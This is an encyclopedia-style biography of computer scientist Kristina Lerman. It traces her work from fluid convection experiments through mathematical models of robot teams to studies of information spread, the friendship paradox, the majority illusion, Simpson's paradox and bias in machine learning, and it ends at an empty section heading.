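# Kristina Lerman: from physics to computational social science at USC and Indiana University

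## From fluid physics to models of robot teams, 1989 to 2006

Kristina Lerman is an American computer scientist with degrees in physics. She studies how social networks, algorithms and emotions shape what people do online. She spent 27 years at the University of Southern California (USC), according to *Kristina Lerman*, her faculty page at Indiana University, where she is now a professor of informatics. Her field, computational social science, is the study of social behaviour with large datasets, mathematical models and machine learning. Other physicists have made the same move. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2024) is an interview with one of them, Hyejin Youn. As a graduate student, Youn co-wrote a paper showing that drivers who each choose their own route can slow one another down considerably, much as robots do in Lerman's early models.

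Most of the dates below come from her CV at the USC Information Sciences Institute (ISI), where she worked throughout her USC years.

- 1989: A.B. in physics, Princeton University
- 1990 to 1995: research assistant in physics, University of California, Santa Barbara; Ph.D. in December 1995
- 1996 to 1998: systems programmer at Quarterdeck Office Systems, a maker of utility software for personal computers
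- June 1998: computer scientist at ISI
- July 2003: project leader at ISI
- March 2004: assistant research professor in USC's computer science department, until June 2012
- June 2018: principal scientist at ISI
- July 2020: research professor of computer science
- Later: senior principal scientist at ISI, then professor at Indiana University

Lerman's CV lists no faculty rank from 2012 to 2020. For her student years, the USC Information Sciences Institute's *Honors & Patents* lists a DuPont award in 1989 and a Patricia Roberts Harris Fellowship, a federal graduate award, from 1989 to 1991.

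### A laboratory that runs on grants

ISI began in 1972, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, told Keith Uncapher, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, that it would fund a centre for emerging technologies if he created and led one. The University of California, Los Angeles, wanted 15 months to decide, but USC's trustees took five days, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Origins*. The centre opened within a month as a largely autonomous arm of the engineering school. Uncapher insisted on a site away from the campus, and the institute is in Marina del Rey, on the coast. In USC Viterbi's *USC's Information Sciences Institute Celebrates 50 Years of Innovation* (2022), the dean of engineering, Yannis Yortsos, recalled the institute's part in founding the internet. Federal agencies and companies now pay for nearly $100 million of research there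 a year, according to USC Computer Science's *CS@SC Institutes*.

Lerman's university titles were research titles. Under USC's *Faculty Titles and Modifiers*, research faculty mainly do research, usually on external funding, and may teach only a little. They are not on the tenure track. Many are paid from their grants, so a gap between grants can mean a gap in pay. In its *RTPC Faculty Affairs Committee Final Report, 2017-18* (2019), a USC Academic Senate committee warned that a funding programme may shrink, close or change its focus, and reported that researchers in some parts of the university had worked for long periods on little or no salary. It named ISI among the units that already had a way of covering such gaps, though ISI's arrangements may have been different when Lerman received her first grants, long before the report.

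Those first grants funded work on the mathematics of multi-agent systems, which are groups of robots, programs or people whose separate decisions produce a joint result. DARPA provided $735,415 for five years from July 2000, with the USC roboticist Maja Matarić as co-investigator. The National Science Foundation (NSF) provided $68,000 for 18 months from September 2000, under a programme for women in science and engineering. It also provided $450,000 from November 2004 for a second project with Matarić, on generating robot controllers automatically.

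### Convection in alcohol and water

Lerman did her doctoral work at Santa Barbara under Guenter Ahlers and David Cannell. Her experiments were on convection, the motion that starts when a layer of fluid gets hot enough from below. In a pure liquid, heat at first conducts upward and the liquid stays still. Past a threshold temperature difference, warm liquid rises, cool liquid sinks, and the layer forms steady rolls.

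A mixture of ethanol and water is more complicated, because the temperature difference also slightly separates the two liquids. In the mixtures relevant here, the heavier, water-rich liquid collects near the warm bottom, which counteracts the lift from the heat. Heat spreads through the layer much faster than alcohol does, so the effect of the separation lags behind the effect of the heat. As a result, the first motion to appear is a travelling wave, a pattern of rolls that drifts across the cell.

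Lerman, Bodenschatz and colleagues (1993), in *Transient localized states in 2d binary liquid convection*, followed what happened next in a round cell whose radius was 11.6 times its depth. Waves first travelled along the radius. Usually the convection then concentrated along one diameter of the cell, then along another roughly at right angles to it, and back again. After some cycles the convecting region often shrank to a single pulse, a patch of travelling waves surrounded by motionless liquid. Experimenters had seen very similar pulses in one-dimensional channels. In the round cell, each pulse eventually either died away, leaving only conduction, or spread until it filled or nearly filled the cell.

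Physicists describe such mixtures by a separation ratio, which compares the density difference due to the unmixing with the density difference due to temperature itself. In a follow-up, *Different convection dynamics in mixtures with the same separation ratio*, Lerman, Ahlers and Cannell (1996) prepared two mixtures with the same ratio, about −0.08, but very different concentrations, 0.250 and 0.011. The first settled within about a day into a steady pattern across the whole cell. In the second, over a range of temperature differences, disordered patches of convection came and went for many days without settling. Some other property of the liquid, presumably how fast alcohol diffuses through it, must therefore affect the behaviour too.

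### Quarterdeck, and data from web pages

Lerman was writing software at Quarterdeck by the time the second paper came out, and she joined ISI two and a half years later. She has talked about the change of field on an ISI podcast with Adam Russell, the head of the institute's AI division. USC Viterbi's *I love OpenAI tools they save me so much time* (2024) introduces the episode as the story of her path to AI "from photography to physics".

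Early in her time at ISI, Lerman also worked on extracting data from web pages. An online shop may use the same layout for a thousand product pages, and a person can easily see which text is the price, but the page may not label it as a price. Computer scientists call such documents semistructured. One solution is rule induction, in which a person marks the price on a few pages and a program learns a rule for finding it on the rest, for instance from the text that always comes just before and after it. When the shop redesigns its site, the rule fails and the program has to learn a new one. Lerman and Steven Minton received a US patent in 2004 for "Hierarchical Rule Induction and Re-induction for Extracting Data from Semistructured Documents", where "re-induction" means learning the new rule.

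ISI's Intelligent Systems Division gave Lerman its research award in 1999 and 2003. Aram Galstyan, her main partner in the robot work, also won it in 2003. He also came from physics and had a doctorate from the University of Utah, according to USC Viterbi's *Aram Galstyan*. The two later co-wrote a survey of algorithmic fairness.

### Equations for a team of robots

Each robot sensed only what was near it, followed a short program and had no leader. Such teams are cheap and can lose a robot with little effect, but it is hard to predict the team's behavior from the program. Experiments with real robots are slow and small in scale. Simulations are faster, but they take longer with every robot added and must be rerun whenever a setting changes. Lerman and Galstyan wanted equations that describe the team as a whole, because these take no longer to solve for 5,000 robots than for five.

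Lerman, Galstyan and Tad Hogg of Hewlett-Packard set out the method as a recipe in their review, *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*.

1. List the states a robot can be in, such as searching or carrying something home, so that every robot is in exactly one of them at any moment. Lump together small actions that need no separate account.
2. Estimate how often robots pass from each state to each other state. Simple geometry may be enough. A robot that moves at 8 centimetres a second and detects objects across a width of 14 centimetres sweeps 112 square centimetres every second. In a round arena with a radius of 40 centimetres, it should come across any given object about 0.02 times a second.
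3. Write one equation for each state k, where Nₖ is the average number of robots in it: dNₖ/dt = (inflow to state k) − (outflow from state k). The inflow adds up, over all the other states, the number of robots there times their rate of moving to k. The outflow is Nₖ times the total rate of leaving k.
4. Solve the equations for the averages over time, or set the left-hand sides to zero to find where the team settles.

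These are rate equations, which chemists use for reactions and ecologists for predators and prey. They hold for robots whose next move depends only on their present state (the Markov property). How often searching robots bump into one another depends on the product of two fluctuating numbers, and the modellers approximate the average of that product by the product of the averages. This introduces little error when the team is nearly always close to its average condition.

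Lerman's convection experiments may have led her to robot teams. This is an inference, though the review offers some support for it. The review defends the use of averages by what physicists call separation of scales. The details of what individuals do matter only because they set the numbers in the large-scale equation, so very different systems can obey the same one. Its example is a single model that covers patterns in both convecting fluids and reacting chemicals.

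### How many robots are too many

The main test case was foraging, in which robots wander around an arena, pick up small pucks and carry them to a home area at its edge. When two robots come close, each stops, turns through a random angle and drives on, which takes time away from foraging. A larger team has more robots to collect pucks but also more of these encounters.

The robots' actual controller had eight behaviours. The model needs four states: searching (S robots), homing with a puck (H), avoiding a collision while searching (A), and avoiding one while homing (B). With N robots in all and M pucks not yet delivered, the equation for the searchers, in slightly simplified notation, is

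dS/dt = −αₚS(M − H − B) − αᵣS(S + N) + H/τₕ + A/τ

The first term subtracts searchers that find a puck, and its bracket excludes pucks that other robots are already carrying. The second subtracts searchers that meet another robot, with an extra S because when two searchers meet, both stop searching. The last two terms add back robots that resume searching after an average time τₕ to get home or τ to complete an avoidance. The constants αₚ and αᵣ are the rates of detecting a puck and a robot.

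Homing takes longer as the team grows. In the model, the homing time is τₕ = τₕ⁰(1 + αᵣ′τN), where τₕ⁰ is the time without collisions and αᵣ′ is the rate of meeting other robots on the way home. Lerman and her co-authors set αᵣ′ at twice αᵣ because crowding had been worst near home in earlier experiments. With their values (τₕ⁰ of 16 seconds, τ of 3 seconds, αᵣ′ of 0.08), a robot in a team of five takes about 35 seconds to get home, compared with 16 seconds without collisions.

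The model predicts an optimal team size. As robots join, the time to clear the arena falls to a minimum and then rises. The work done per robot drops with every addition, even while the team as a whole is still getting faster. The optimum exists because the robots have to make the trip home. Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, also modelled a simpler task in which robots only pick things up. In that task, a bigger team did more work in total, though less than proportionally more.

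To check the equations, Lerman and colleagues simulated the foraging task with one to ten robots and twenty pucks in Player/Stage, a robot simulator. The results agreed well with the equations, though the test was not fully independent.

The robots existed only in software simulations. Each avoidance took longer as the team grew, because a robot turning away from one neighbour met the next. The modellers accounted for this in the equations by making the avoidance time, τ, increase linearly with the number of robots.

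The optimum also depends on the layout. Sugawara and coworkers, another robotics group, had found that for robots that do not communicate, the time to finish is inversely proportional to the number of robots, so adding more never becomes a hindrance. Their home area was in the middle of the arena, where robots can approach from all sides. Lerman and her co-authors attributed the disagreement to the home's location, since a home at the edge produces a queue.

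### Waiting for help

A second case involved cooperation. Auke Ijspeert, Alcherio Martinoli and others had set up an experiment in which two to six small robots pulled four sticks out of holes in the floor. One robot could lift a stick only halfway. It then held on until a second robot came along and pulled the stick out, or until it gave up and went back to searching. The designer had to choose how long a robot should wait before giving up.

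*A Macroscopic Analytical Model of Collaboration in Distributed Robotic Systems*, which Lerman and Galstyan wrote with Martinoli and Ijspeert, gives rate equations for the stick-pulling task. The simplest version has two states, searching and gripping. If n is the fraction of robots searching, sticks come out at a rate proportional to n(1 − n), because each success needs one searching robot and one gripping robot. This rate is highest when n is one half, so the best waiting time keeps half the team searching.

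There is a best time to let go only if β, the number of robots per stick, is below a critical value. Tests with two real robots had shown that a robot was only 35 per cent as likely to grab a stick held by another robot as a free one, which puts the critical value at 2/(1 + 0.35), or about 1.48. Above that, more than half the robots are always searching, and a robot does best to hold on indefinitely. Six robots and four sticks give a β of 1.5, just above the critical value, and the experiments had shown a best waiting time for small teams but none for the largest. This result is stronger than the foraging one because Ijspeert's group had worked with physical robots as well as simulated ones, and the equations reproduced the pattern with very little detail.

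### When the average misleads

Rate equations describe the average of many runs, and a single run of a small team can go quite differently. In the stick-pulling model, for example, with ten sticks and eight robots that never give up waiting for help, the equations settle with about 7 per cent of the robots still searching, which is 0.6 of a robot. In a real team, all eight robots would eventually be holding sticks at the same time, and with none left to help, they would stay stuck for good.

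How large a group must be for an averaged model to work depends on the task. The review cites work on ants in which the averaged and exact models agreed in groups of as few as ten, and a more detailed model of stick-pulling, by Martinoli and a colleague, that matched simulations with eight robots. Much of the foraging test, with its one to ten robots, lay at or below that range, so only averages over repeated runs could be expected to fit. The simple geometry behind the rates also no longer applies if all the pucks lie in one heap. Averages are also unsuited to questions about extremes, such as how long a team will take to find the last mine in a field.

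Memory was a further limit, since a robot that learns from past observations breaks the Markov condition. Lerman, Jones, Galstyan and Matarić addressed this in 2006 in *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*. Their robots had to divide themselves between red and green tasks without communicating or having a count of each kind. Each robot kept a short record of the tasks it had recently encountered and switched colour with a probability equal to the other colour's share of that record. If the record was empty, the robot kept its current colour.

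An exact treatment is very hard, because a robot's record at one moment overlaps with its record a moment later. The modellers ignored the overlap and treated each record as a new random draw, which let them use a rate equation again. When the mix of tasks is fixed, the equation settles at the right division of robots. If 30 per cent of the tasks are red, then on average 30 per cent of the robots work on red ones, however short their memories. A short memory only slows the approach to this division, because more robots have nothing on record and do not switch. The predictions agreed closely with simulations. In June 2006 another NSF grant began, providing $268,000 over three years to study adaptation in multi-agent systems.

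## How information and false impressions spread on social media, 2006 to 2020

In May and June 2006 Lerman was collecting data from Digg, a website where people posted links to news stories and voted for the ones they liked. Her earlier models described robots whose programs she knew. She had no such knowledge of Digg's users, but the site recorded who voted for each story, when, and whom each voter followed. By 2009 she was also using similar records from Twitter.

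Lerman and Ghosh (2010) explain in *Information Contagion* why records from Digg and Twitter were valuable. Researchers who traced email petitions or blog posts could usually see only the messages, and had to infer from these who was in contact with whom. Someone who had already forwarded a petition would not forward it again when a second friend sent it, so the tie to the second friend left no trace. Digg and Twitter listed these ties separately from the votes and messages. Users on both sites could follow people who did not follow them back, and Lerman calls everyone a user follows that user's friends.

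### Predicting votes on Digg

Lerman and Tad Hogg, her co-author on the review of the robot models, tried to predict how many votes a new story would eventually receive. An experiment by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and two colleagues gave reason to think this could not be done. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, they made some songs far more popular than others of similar quality. In *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News*, Lerman and Hogg (2010) waited for a story's first few votes and then modelled how the website would turn them into more.

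A visitor could come across a story in three places. New stories went onto an "upcoming" list for up to 24 hours, with the newest at the top and 15 to a page. Digg promoted about a hundred stories a day to its front page, out of more than 16,000 submissions by 2010. A third page showed users what their friends had recently submitted or voted for. The model is a rate equation, like those for the robots:

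dN/dt = r × (front + upcoming + friends)

N is the number of votes so far. Each term in brackets is the number of people per minute who find the story in a given place, and together the terms make up its visibility. The factor r is how interesting the story is, meaning the chance that someone who sees it votes for it.

A story's visibility depended heavily on the site's layout. By Lerman and Hogg's estimates, a story moved down the upcoming list by one page about every 17 minutes, but took about five and a half hours to move down a page on the front-page list. Each vote also showed the story to the voter's followers. The first vote added about 51 new people, and the tenth only about 12.

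The May data covered 2,152 stories, of which Digg promoted 510. Lerman and Hogg chose the r that best fitted each story's votes. A story about the price of Nintendo's Wii console got 1,310 votes and had an r of 0.57, while one about drawing websites as graphs got 1,204 votes with an r of only 0.03. The only other quantity in the model that differs between stories is the submitter's number of followers, so in the model the second story's votes were due mainly to its audience. The model also gave the correct promotion result for 95 per cent of the May stories, but this was not a forecast, because Lerman and Hogg estimated r from each story's later votes as well as its early ones.

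To forecast a story's final votes, Lerman and Hogg estimated r from its early votes alone. In the May data, using the first four observations of each promoted story, the correlation between predicted and final votes was 0.87, compared with 0.75 from extending the early rate of voting. For 201 front-page stories from June, using the first 20 votes, the correlations were only 0.49 for the model and 0.44 for extending the early rate. The June test is fairer because Lerman and Hogg had set the model's parameters with the May data, and some of the "early" May observations came many hours after submission.

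They also used the model to predict which of 39 June stories from Digg's top users would pass 505 votes. It was correct for 30 stories, compared with 27 for an older method based on how many early voters were followers of the submitter or of previous voters. But only four stories passed 505 votes, so predicting that none would pass would have been correct for 35. The model was still of some use for finding popular stories, since the 11 it picked included three of those four. Later that year, *Using Stochastic Models to Describe and Predict Social Dynamics of Web Users* (2010) improved the predictions by allowing for differences in voters' interests.

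### How far news travels between followers

Rumi Ghosh, also at ISI, studied the network itself with Lerman. Their Digg data covered 3,553 front-page stories from June 2009 and about three million votes by 139,409 people. Their Twitter data covered 398 widely shared stories and 137,582 users, and they treated retweeting (sharing a message again) as voting. They counted a vote as a "fan vote" if the voter followed the submitter or an earlier voter.

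Before a story reached Digg's front page, 74 per cent of its new votes came from fans of earlier voters. Afterwards only about 30 per cent did, because the front page showed the story to many people with no tie to earlier voters. On Twitter the equivalent share rose slowly from about 40 to 55 per cent. Digg's users were more tightly interlinked, and stories there at first spread faster among followers. Stories on Twitter spread more slowly but reached further. Lerman, Ghosh and Surachawala (2012) returned to the comparison in *Social Contagion*.

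A fan vote does not prove that the voter found the story through a friend. People tend to follow others with similar interests, and a follower might have found the same story on the front page. The sample also left out stories that never became popular.

Lerman and Ghosh concluded that news reaches many people through these networks. Lerman later took a much less favourable view, which the figures from their study partly support. A front-page story on Digg drew about 104 votes from fans on average, less than 0.1 per cent of the active voters.

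### Why news does not spread like a virus

Saying that a video or a story "goes viral" compares its spread to an epidemic. In the standard model of an epidemic on a network, each contact with an infected friend carries the same independent chance of infection, μ. After k contacts, the chance of infection is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. If μ is 10 per cent, the chance is 41 per cent after five contacts and 65 per cent after ten. Above a critical value of μ, which depends only on the network, an outbreak can reach a large part of the population.

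Lerman (2016), in *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits*, reviewed evidence that almost nothing online spreads like a virus. The biggest story on Digg, about Michael Jackson's death, reached about 5 per cent of active users. The next biggest reached under 2 per cent, and most front-page stories reached under 0.1 per cent. Lerman thought it implausible that stories spread so little because everything people share is dull. The shape of the network did not explain the limited spread either, because simulated diseases spread widely on Digg's real network.

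Her explanation is limited attention. People can pass on a virus without knowing they have it, but they have to notice a message before sharing it. Lerman and Hogg paid people online to look through lists of 100 items and recommend the interesting ones. Items in the top five or so positions got three to five times as much attention as those between positions 40 and 75, just because of their position. Digg and Twitter put the newest items at the top, so each new arrival pushed the rest down. The feed of someone with 250 friends moves much faster than that of someone with ten, so a given message drops out of sight sooner. The best-connected people, who would be the superspreaders of a disease, are therefore less likely to pass on any particular item.

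Averaged across all users, the chance of sharing an item rose with the first few exposures and then fell, as if people got tired of seeing the same thing. When researchers separated Twitter users with many friends from those with few, the chance of sharing rose steadily with exposure in both groups. Only people with many friends can see the same item shared by many friends, and these people share less, so they lower the combined average at high numbers of exposures. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which Lerman later studied in its own right.

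The finding complicates one of the review's other arguments. In an earlier simulation by Lerman, Ghosh and Greg Ver Steeg, people who did not share an item at their first exposure never shared it. The simulated outbreaks were about a tenth the size that the disease model predicts, which is close to the size of those on Digg. But the rule came from the combined curve, so it produced realistic sizes without describing how either group behaves. A later model by Nathan Hodas and Lerman used the time since each exposure to estimate whether a user would still see the item. Its predictions closely matched how often people shared something in the next 30 seconds.

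### Why your friends have more friends than you

Following more people crowds a feed faster than one might expect because of the friendship paradox, which the sociologist Scott Feld described in 1991. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do. In a group of five, for example, one person might be friends with the other four, who have no other friends. The five have an average of 1.6 friends, but four of them have a friend with four friends. This happens because the most connected person appears in four friend lists and everyone else appears in one.

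The size of the effect has a simple formula. Pick a person at random, and then pick a friend by choosing one entry at random from everyone's friend lists. The friend's average number of friends exceeds the person's by

(variance of the number of friends) ÷ (average number of friends)

For the five people, the difference is 1.44 ÷ 1.6, or 0.9, so a friend picked this way has 2.5 friends on average. The difference is zero only if everyone has the same number of friends.

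In *Friendship Paradox Redux*, Hodas, Kooti and Lerman (2013) studied 5.8 million Twitter users. Of these users, 98 per cent followed fewer people than their friends (the people they followed) did on average, and the friends typically followed ten times as many. Over two months, 88 per cent of users also posted less than their friends did on average. As a result, doubling the number of friends multiplied incoming tweets by about 2.2. The paper received an honourable mention at the 2013 International AAAI Conference on Weblogs and Social Media.

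A single celebrity can produce the ordinary friendship paradox. If nine of a person's friends have five friends each and the tenth has 1,000, the average is 104.5, far more than most of them have. In 2014, Farshad Kooti, Hodas and Lerman therefore proposed a strong friendship paradox, which compares a person with the median friend and holds when most of the person's friends have more friends than they do.

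Wu, Percus and Lerman (2017), in *Neighbor-Neighbor Correlations Explain Measurement Bias in Networks*, found the strong form for 75 to 90 per cent of the nodes (members of a network, such as people, web pages or words) in six networks, including 84 per cent on the blogging site LiveJournal. A few very popular nodes cannot by themselves explain this, because extreme values have little effect on a median. The researchers first predicted the percentage using only the popularity of linked pairs. For a map of the internet, they got 95.8 per cent, while the true figure was 88.6. When they also accounted for whether a node's neighbours resemble one another in popularity, the prediction fell to 90.4.

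### The majority illusion

If only the hub in the group of five smokes, smokers are 20 per cent of the group, but the other four people see that all their friends smoke. If one of those four is the only smoker instead, the share is still 20 per cent, but the hub sees one smoker among four friends and the rest see none.

Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016) named this effect in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*. They measured it as the fraction of all nodes for which more than half of the neighbours have a trait that is rare in the network overall. Some of the best-known examples use a looser standard. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (Lerman, 2024) describes a karate club in which eight of 34 members have a trait and 24 of the other 26 see it in at least half of their friends. Some of those 24 may therefore see only an even split.

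The statistical model has two steps. The first finds the chance that a neighbour of someone with k friends has the trait:

P(trait | k) = Σ P(trait | k′) × P(k′ | k)

Here k′ is the neighbour's number of friends, and the sum runs over all its possible values. The second step is to calculate the chance that more than half of the k neighbours have the trait, treating them as independent draws. For someone with three friends, that means at least two. If each friend has a 5 per cent chance of having the trait, the probability is about 0.7 per cent. If popular people are more likely to have the trait, so that each friend's chance is 40 per cent, the probability is about 35 per cent. Averaging this probability over everyone in the network gives the size of the illusion.

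The important quantity is the correlation between popularity and the trait. In the group of five, this correlation is 1 when the hub is the smoker and −0.25 when someone else is. To vary it, Lerman and her co-authors gave the trait to nodes at random, then repeatedly moved the trait from less popular nodes to more popular ones. They also varied assortativity, the correlation between the popularity of linked nodes. Assortativity is negative when popular nodes tend to link to unpopular ones, as in the group of five.

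In artificial networks of 10,000 nodes with a few very large hubs, 60 to 80 per cent of nodes could see a majority with the trait when only 5 per cent had it. The effect was much weaker when links were random and popularity was more even. The authors then turned to six real networks:

| Network | Nodes | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| Physics co-authors | 9,877 | 0.27 |
| Human protein interactions | 6,327 | 0.25 |
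| Digg | 27,567 | 0.17 |
| Enron email | 36,692 | −0.11 |
| Twitter | 23,025 | −0.14 |
| Political blogs | 1,490 | −0.22 |

In the last three networks, when the correlation was strong enough, as many as 60 to 70 per cent of nodes had a majority of neighbours with a trait that only 20 per cent of all nodes had. The effect was smaller in the first three. The model fitted most of these results, but it needed the full pattern of who links to whom, because the strength of the illusion can differ between two networks with the same assortativity.

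The researchers assigned made-up traits to members of these real networks and chose how strongly the traits correlated with popularity. The results show what can happen in such networks, but not how often real opinions are distributed this way.

### Which networks allow it

Mathematicians and computer scientists have since studied the illusion more generally. They usually count any minority, even 49 per cent, whereas the 2016 paper was about rare traits. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (Schierreich and Schlotter, 2026) gives an example with ten people. Four hold a minority opinion and are all friends with one another. Each of the other six has just one friend, who is one of the four. For everyone in the network, including the four, most friends hold the minority opinion.

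*On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) proves that in any network, some arrangement of two opinions puts more than half of the members under at least a weak majority illusion, in which seeing a tie among one's friends also counts. The full illusion can affect a majority even in some networks where everyone has the same number of friends, so it does not require the friendship paradox.

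In *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*, Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) asked how likely the majority illusion is to affect more than half of a network as the network grows. If opinions are random, the probability falls to zero in the kinds of network they studied. If opinions depend on popularity, it still falls to zero when links are purely random, but it can rise to one in a more realistic model with big hubs and links that depend partly on distance. This supports the 2016 paper's emphasis on correlation, at least for large networks.

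It is also hard to tell whether a given network is vulnerable. Grandi, Ramanujan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, proved that deciding whether any arrangement of opinions would produce the illusion is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Removing an existing illusion by adding or deleting ties is also NP-complete. Schierreich and Schlotter found some easier cases, such as networks that split into small separate groups when a few celebrities are removed.

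This difficulty applies to checking all the opinions people might hold. A company that already knows its users' opinions and ties only has to count the opinions among each user's friends to see who is under the illusion now.

### Hashtags that look popular

Four years after the majority illusion paper, Lerman had results for real traits. In *Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks*, Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2020) treated the use of a hashtag, a label that marks a tweet's topic, as the trait. They started with 100 Twitter users who had discussed California ballot measures in 2012 and added people those users followed, for a core of 5,599. They then collected posts from June to November 2014 by the core users and everyone they followed, over 600,000 people in all.

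For each hashtag, they averaged the share of each user's friends who had used it, then subtracted the share of all people who had used it. In the group of five with the smoking hub, this "local perception bias" would be 80 minus 20, or 60 percentage points. Of 1,153 popular hashtags, 865 had a positive bias. The most extreme was #ferguson, about the police killing of Michael Brown in Missouri. Only 3.1 per cent of people had used it, compared with an average of 12.1 per cent of a user's friends.

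The bias cannot be negative, meaning that a hashtag cannot look rarer than it is, if two conditions both hold. People with many followers must be at least as likely as others to use the hashtag, and the followers of those who use it must not follow unusually many people. The second condition matters because each person makes up a smaller share of a user's friends when the user follows more people. For a user who follows ten people, each is a tenth of their friends. Some tags did look rarer than they were, including #oscars and several that people used to gain followers.

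The sample began with politically active users and lacked data on who else followed them, so the exact figures may not hold for Twitter as a whole. Still, people had chosen to use the hashtags, so this is better evidence than the 2016 experiments gave that real traits can look much more common than they are.

The same paper describes a polling method that uses the paradox. Pollsters usually ask random people about themselves. This method picks people in proportion to how many friends they have, asks each what share of their friends has the trait, and averages the answers. Someone with 300 friends reports on 300 people, so the estimate varies less from one sample to the next, but it may be wrong on average. In the example of five people, half the picks would be the hub, who would report that no friends smoke, and half would be one of the others, who would report that 100 per cent do. The average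 answer would be 50 per cent, although only 20 per cent of the five smoke.

In simulated polls of 250 Twitter users out of 5,409, the method beat asking random users about themselves for more than 80 per cent of hashtags, and beat asking random users about their friends for just over 55 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from asking about friends, and less from choosing well-connected people. The simulated users knew exactly what their friends had posted, which real people would not.

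### From seeing to believing

None of this work measured what people believed. The Twitter study calculated "perception" from friends' posts, including posts the user may never have read. Lerman's research on attention suggests that people with many friends miss many of their posts.

In their 2016 paper, Lerman and her colleagues link the illusion to behaviour through a threshold model, in which people adopt a behaviour once more than a certain share of their friends have. With a threshold of one half, the other four people all start to smoke if the hub smokes, but nobody starts if the only smoker is someone else. This result follows from the model's rule, so it is not evidence that people act this way. Lerman and her colleagues suggest that the illusion may help explain sudden changes of opinion in the Arab Spring and on gay marriage, but they have no data on either, and they leave its effect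 on collective behaviour to further research.

Lerman's review from the same year gives some reason for doubt. Once she allowed for what users could see, the chance that they would share something on Digg or Twitter rose with each exposure, and they did not need to see it from a majority of their friends. Thresholds may matter more for costly or risky behaviour, such as joining a protest, but votes and retweets are weak evidence for that.

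College drinking is probably the best case for the illusion, because surveys show that students overestimate how much their peers drink. The illusion would explain this if heavy drinkers are also more popular. But Lerman and colleagues also list other explanations: people hide habits that break the local norm, choose friends like themselves, and judge others by their own behaviour. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who each student's friends are, how much those friends drink, and how much the student thinks everyone else drinks. They would then have to correct the student's estimate and see whether the student's drinking changed.

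## Bias in data and algorithms, 2018 to 2022

Simpson's paradox, which had distorted the Twitter figures on repeated exposure, also affected several other studies of online behaviour, including some of Lerman's own. The paradox occurs when a trend that holds within each group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. Lerman (2017) warned others in her field about it in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, which a journal published in 2018.

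Made-up numbers illustrate how this can happen. In this example, light users follow few people and heavy users follow many, and the numbers are counts of users who share a post after seeing it once or five times.

| | One exposure | Five exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 20 of 100 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Heavy users | 1 of 10 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Everyone | 21 of 110 (19.1%) | 18 of 110 (16.4%) |

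In both groups, the rate is one and a half times as high after five exposures as after one. The overall rate still falls because most people who see the post once are light users, who share more readily, while most who see it five times are heavy users. If repetition does encourage both groups to share, a company that looked only at the bottom row and stopped repeating posts would get less sharing.

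### Tired answers on Stack Exchange

One of the paper's real cases comes from Stack Exchange, a website where people answer one another's questions and the asker can accept one answer as the best. Lerman and several colleagues had divided each user's activity into sessions, or stretches without a long break. In the pooled data, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted, as if people improved with practice. But among sessions of the same length, each answer was less likely to be accepted than the one before. The pooled trend rose because people who write many answers in a row also tend to write better ones, and only they write a fourth or fifth answer.

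Lerman's remedy is to split the data into similar groups, here by session length, and check the result with a shuffle test. For Stack Exchange, the researchers randomly shuffled the time gaps between each user's answers but kept the answers in order. This changes where sessions begin and end, so an answer's position in a session no longer means much and any real trend should disappear. In the pooled data the upward trend remained after shuffling, which showed that it came from the mix of users. When the researchers split the shuffled data by session length, the trends mostly disappeared, so the decline in the original data was not just another product of the mix.

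Lerman took the decline as a sign that people's answers get worse as a session goes on. Part of the decline could instead arise because people tend to stop after writing a poor answer. The last answer in a session would then be worse than the others even if nobody got tired, and shuffling would remove that pattern too. But this tendency would not explain a steady decline over the earlier answers.

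To detect Simpson's paradox, a researcher has to know which groups to separate. In *Can you Trust the Trend*, Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) proposed a statistical method for systematically searching a dataset for cases of the paradox. The method can only test characteristics recorded in the data.

### From data to algorithm to user

A misleading trend can do more harm when a program uses it to make decisions about people. Lerman began working on this problem with Fred Morstatter, a computer scientist at ISI who studies social networks and misinformation. In 2019 he was combining human and machine forecasts of events such as protests and changes in the oil price, according to USC Viterbi's *ISI Spotlight* (2019). Lerman and Morstatter worked with Ninareh Mehrabi, Nripsuta Saxena and Aram Galstyan, who had worked with Lerman on robots, to review research on algorithmic fairness, the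 study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equitably. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) circulated two years before it appeared in ACM Computing Surveys.

One of their main examples is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk that an offender will commit another crime. It counted earlier arrests, including those of friends and family, as signs of risk. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely and make more arrests there, so arrests are a poor measure of how dangerous the residents are.

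The survey lists 23 kinds of bias, Simpson's paradox among them. Earlier lists had sorted such biases by whether they came from the data or from users. Mehrabi and colleagues instead placed them around a loop, because a program's decisions affect the data that it or its successors will learn from. A search engine can serve as an illustration:

1. Data to algorithm: the engine learns from past clicks which pages to put at the top.
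2. Algorithm to user: people click more on the top results, partly because of their position, as Lerman and Hogg had found with lists of items.
3. User to data: the engine records the new clicks as evidence that those pages are good, and ranks them highly again.

A page with a small early lead can stay ahead this way even if others are just as good. Bias can enter at any of the three steps, so cleaning the original data may not be enough. One advertisement in the survey, for jobs in science and engineering, was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women than men saw it, because young women cost more to reach and the delivery program was designed to keep costs down.

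In other cases the data are accurate, but it is unclear how a system should use them. In 2018, when women ran 5 per cent of the 500 largest American companies, an image search for women chief executives returned relatively few pictures of women. Mehrabi and colleagues left open whether a search engine should reflect such facts. They acknowledged that their categories overlap. Their list is more useful for finding possible problems than for measuring how much each contributes to an unfair result.

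### Two definitions of fairness

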